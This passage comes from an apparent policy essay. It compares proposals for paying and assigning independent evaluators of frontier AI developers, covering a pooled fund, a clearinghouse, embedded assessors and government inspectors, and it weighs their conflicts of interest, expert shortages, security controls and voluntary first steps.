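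Koivula and Tlaie propose a private fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the first money. That would help the fund start quickly, but it could let developers shape the rules on who qualifies as an assessor.

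Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer and an evaluator agree in advance on the evaluator's access, and that the developer give a reason for refusing any further request. Evaluators keep editorial control, publish at least every three months, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They also avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, so most of their money would have to come from elsewhere. Serious concerns that the developer fails to resolve go to its board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These terms make it harder for a developer to obstruct an assessment, but the developer still decides whether to invite the same evaluator back.

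A law could take that decision away from the developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Charnock and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and that bank regulators keep staff on site at the largest banks.

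| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse, Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | On developers staying in the scheme and on the government that oversees it |
| Assessment fund, Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Mainly developers, in proportion to their investment | On developers' contributions and access |
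| Embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues | The developer and evaluator, by agreement | Mostly someone other than the developer | On the developer's invitation |
| Government evaluators, SAFE AI Act | The government | The government | On political leaders, and on the developer's staff for explanations |

Paying evaluators from a neutral source doesn't give them the computers and models they need. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of government AI safety institutes in three joint tests. It finds that evaluators who designed tests without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. That follows partly from the paper's definition, which requires an independent evaluator to be able to run and repeat its own tests, but it also points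 to a practical gap in a scheme that covers only fees. A fund could also buy computing time and tokens so that evaluators didn't have to accept them as gifts. To test unreleased models, evaluators would still need the developer's consent or a legal right of access.

### Too few experts, or the wrong ones

According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with a past connection to a frontier developer, because so few people have the expertise.

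This is a good argument against the strictest rules on past jobs, but a much weaker one against pooled payment or assignment by a third party, which exclude nobody. Every evaluator who works for developers today could do the same work for a fund. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat study than it needed, partly because the new system paid well.

Money is unlikely to be the main limit. If five developers each paid the lowest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, the fund would have $50 million a year. The 20 evaluators in the earlier example, who would assess each developer twice, would cost $10 million at $500,000 each, including overheads. METR and Redwood Research spent about $400,000 on AI credits during a six-day investigation at OpenAI, and at that rate computing for 50 investigations would add about $20 million. The fund could spend some of the remainder on training people,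 which would ease the shortage within a few years.

A clearinghouse that assigns experts at random might also send a specialist in biological weapons to examine an attack on a power grid. Danielle Li's study of grant reviewers suggests that losing the right specialist can do as much harm as keeping a biased one. The clearinghouse could limit each draw to qualified experts. In Gujarat, the researchers drew only from auditors certified for the class of plant being audited, and gave larger audit firms more work.

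Suppose a clearinghouse has accredited ten evaluators, three of which can test attacks on power grids. It could pick one of those three at random. The developer might need a right to object, for example if the evaluator also worked for a rival. But a developer that could reject two of the three without giving a reason would in effect choose its own evaluator. If only one evaluator were qualified, random selection would be impossible, and a second team's check of the results would matter more.

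### Governments have interests too

A government that pays for evaluations may want favourable results if it is buying a developer's models for its armed forces or hoping that its own country's companies will beat foreign ones. It may also welcome a harsh report about a company that has quarrelled with it. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges part of the problem, saying that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and increased partisan influence on them. Its clearinghouse would still rely on government oversight.

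Every payer has interests, but some arrangements give the payer less control over a particular report. A fee set by formula is harder to cut in retaliation than a yearly grant. A fund that receives money from developers, governments and charities can survive losing one of them. If the evaluator can publish without the funder's approval, the funder has fewer chances to change the findings. These protections apply to developers' money too, so government funding need not be the only alternative to having developers pay evaluators directly.

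### Security and access

Developers reasonably fear letting outsiders see their most valuable secrets. On-site evaluators are likely to see more sensitive material than remote ones, sometimes by accident. As safeguards, Charnock and colleagues propose company-managed laptops, background checks, activity logs and limits on taking copies away. They argue that working on site can make deep access safer because the most sensitive material never has to leave the building.

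These controls can also let a developer choose its evaluator. If it vets every person itself, it can reject those it expects to be tough and cite security as the reason. A clearinghouse could avoid this by having a neutral body clear several teams in advance, then drawing from the cleared list. A second cleared team could also rerun a random fifth of the tests on the developer's own computers, without taking any data off site.

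### What could start without a law

An evaluator can change its own policy to ban staff from owning shares in developers, rotate them between developers and refuse consulting work. A board or panel can usually do the same to cap the number of its members with ties to developers. A developer can sign a contract that gives an evaluator fixed access rights, which the developer cannot cancel after an unwelcome finding. Developers can set up a pooled fund together, and Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run it, partly because agreements between competitors can raise antitrust concerns.

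Customers and insurers could push developers to join. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier models. The Decoder reports that pressure from business customers and insurers could lead to such audits without a government mandate. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to want an accurate report, so it would be a better client for an auditor than the developer would. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from a $1 trillion one. Koivula and Tlaie also accept that the global scale of AI risks makes them hard to insure.

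A developer that expects a bad report from a voluntary fund can leave. Avoiding an audit was harder for plants in Gujarat, because the regulator ordered them to use their assigned auditors and had the power to punish polluters. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the new system failed to submit an audit in each year, some because they disputed that they needed one. Until a law requires developers to take part, the fund could at least announce every departure and say whether an assessment was under way at the time.
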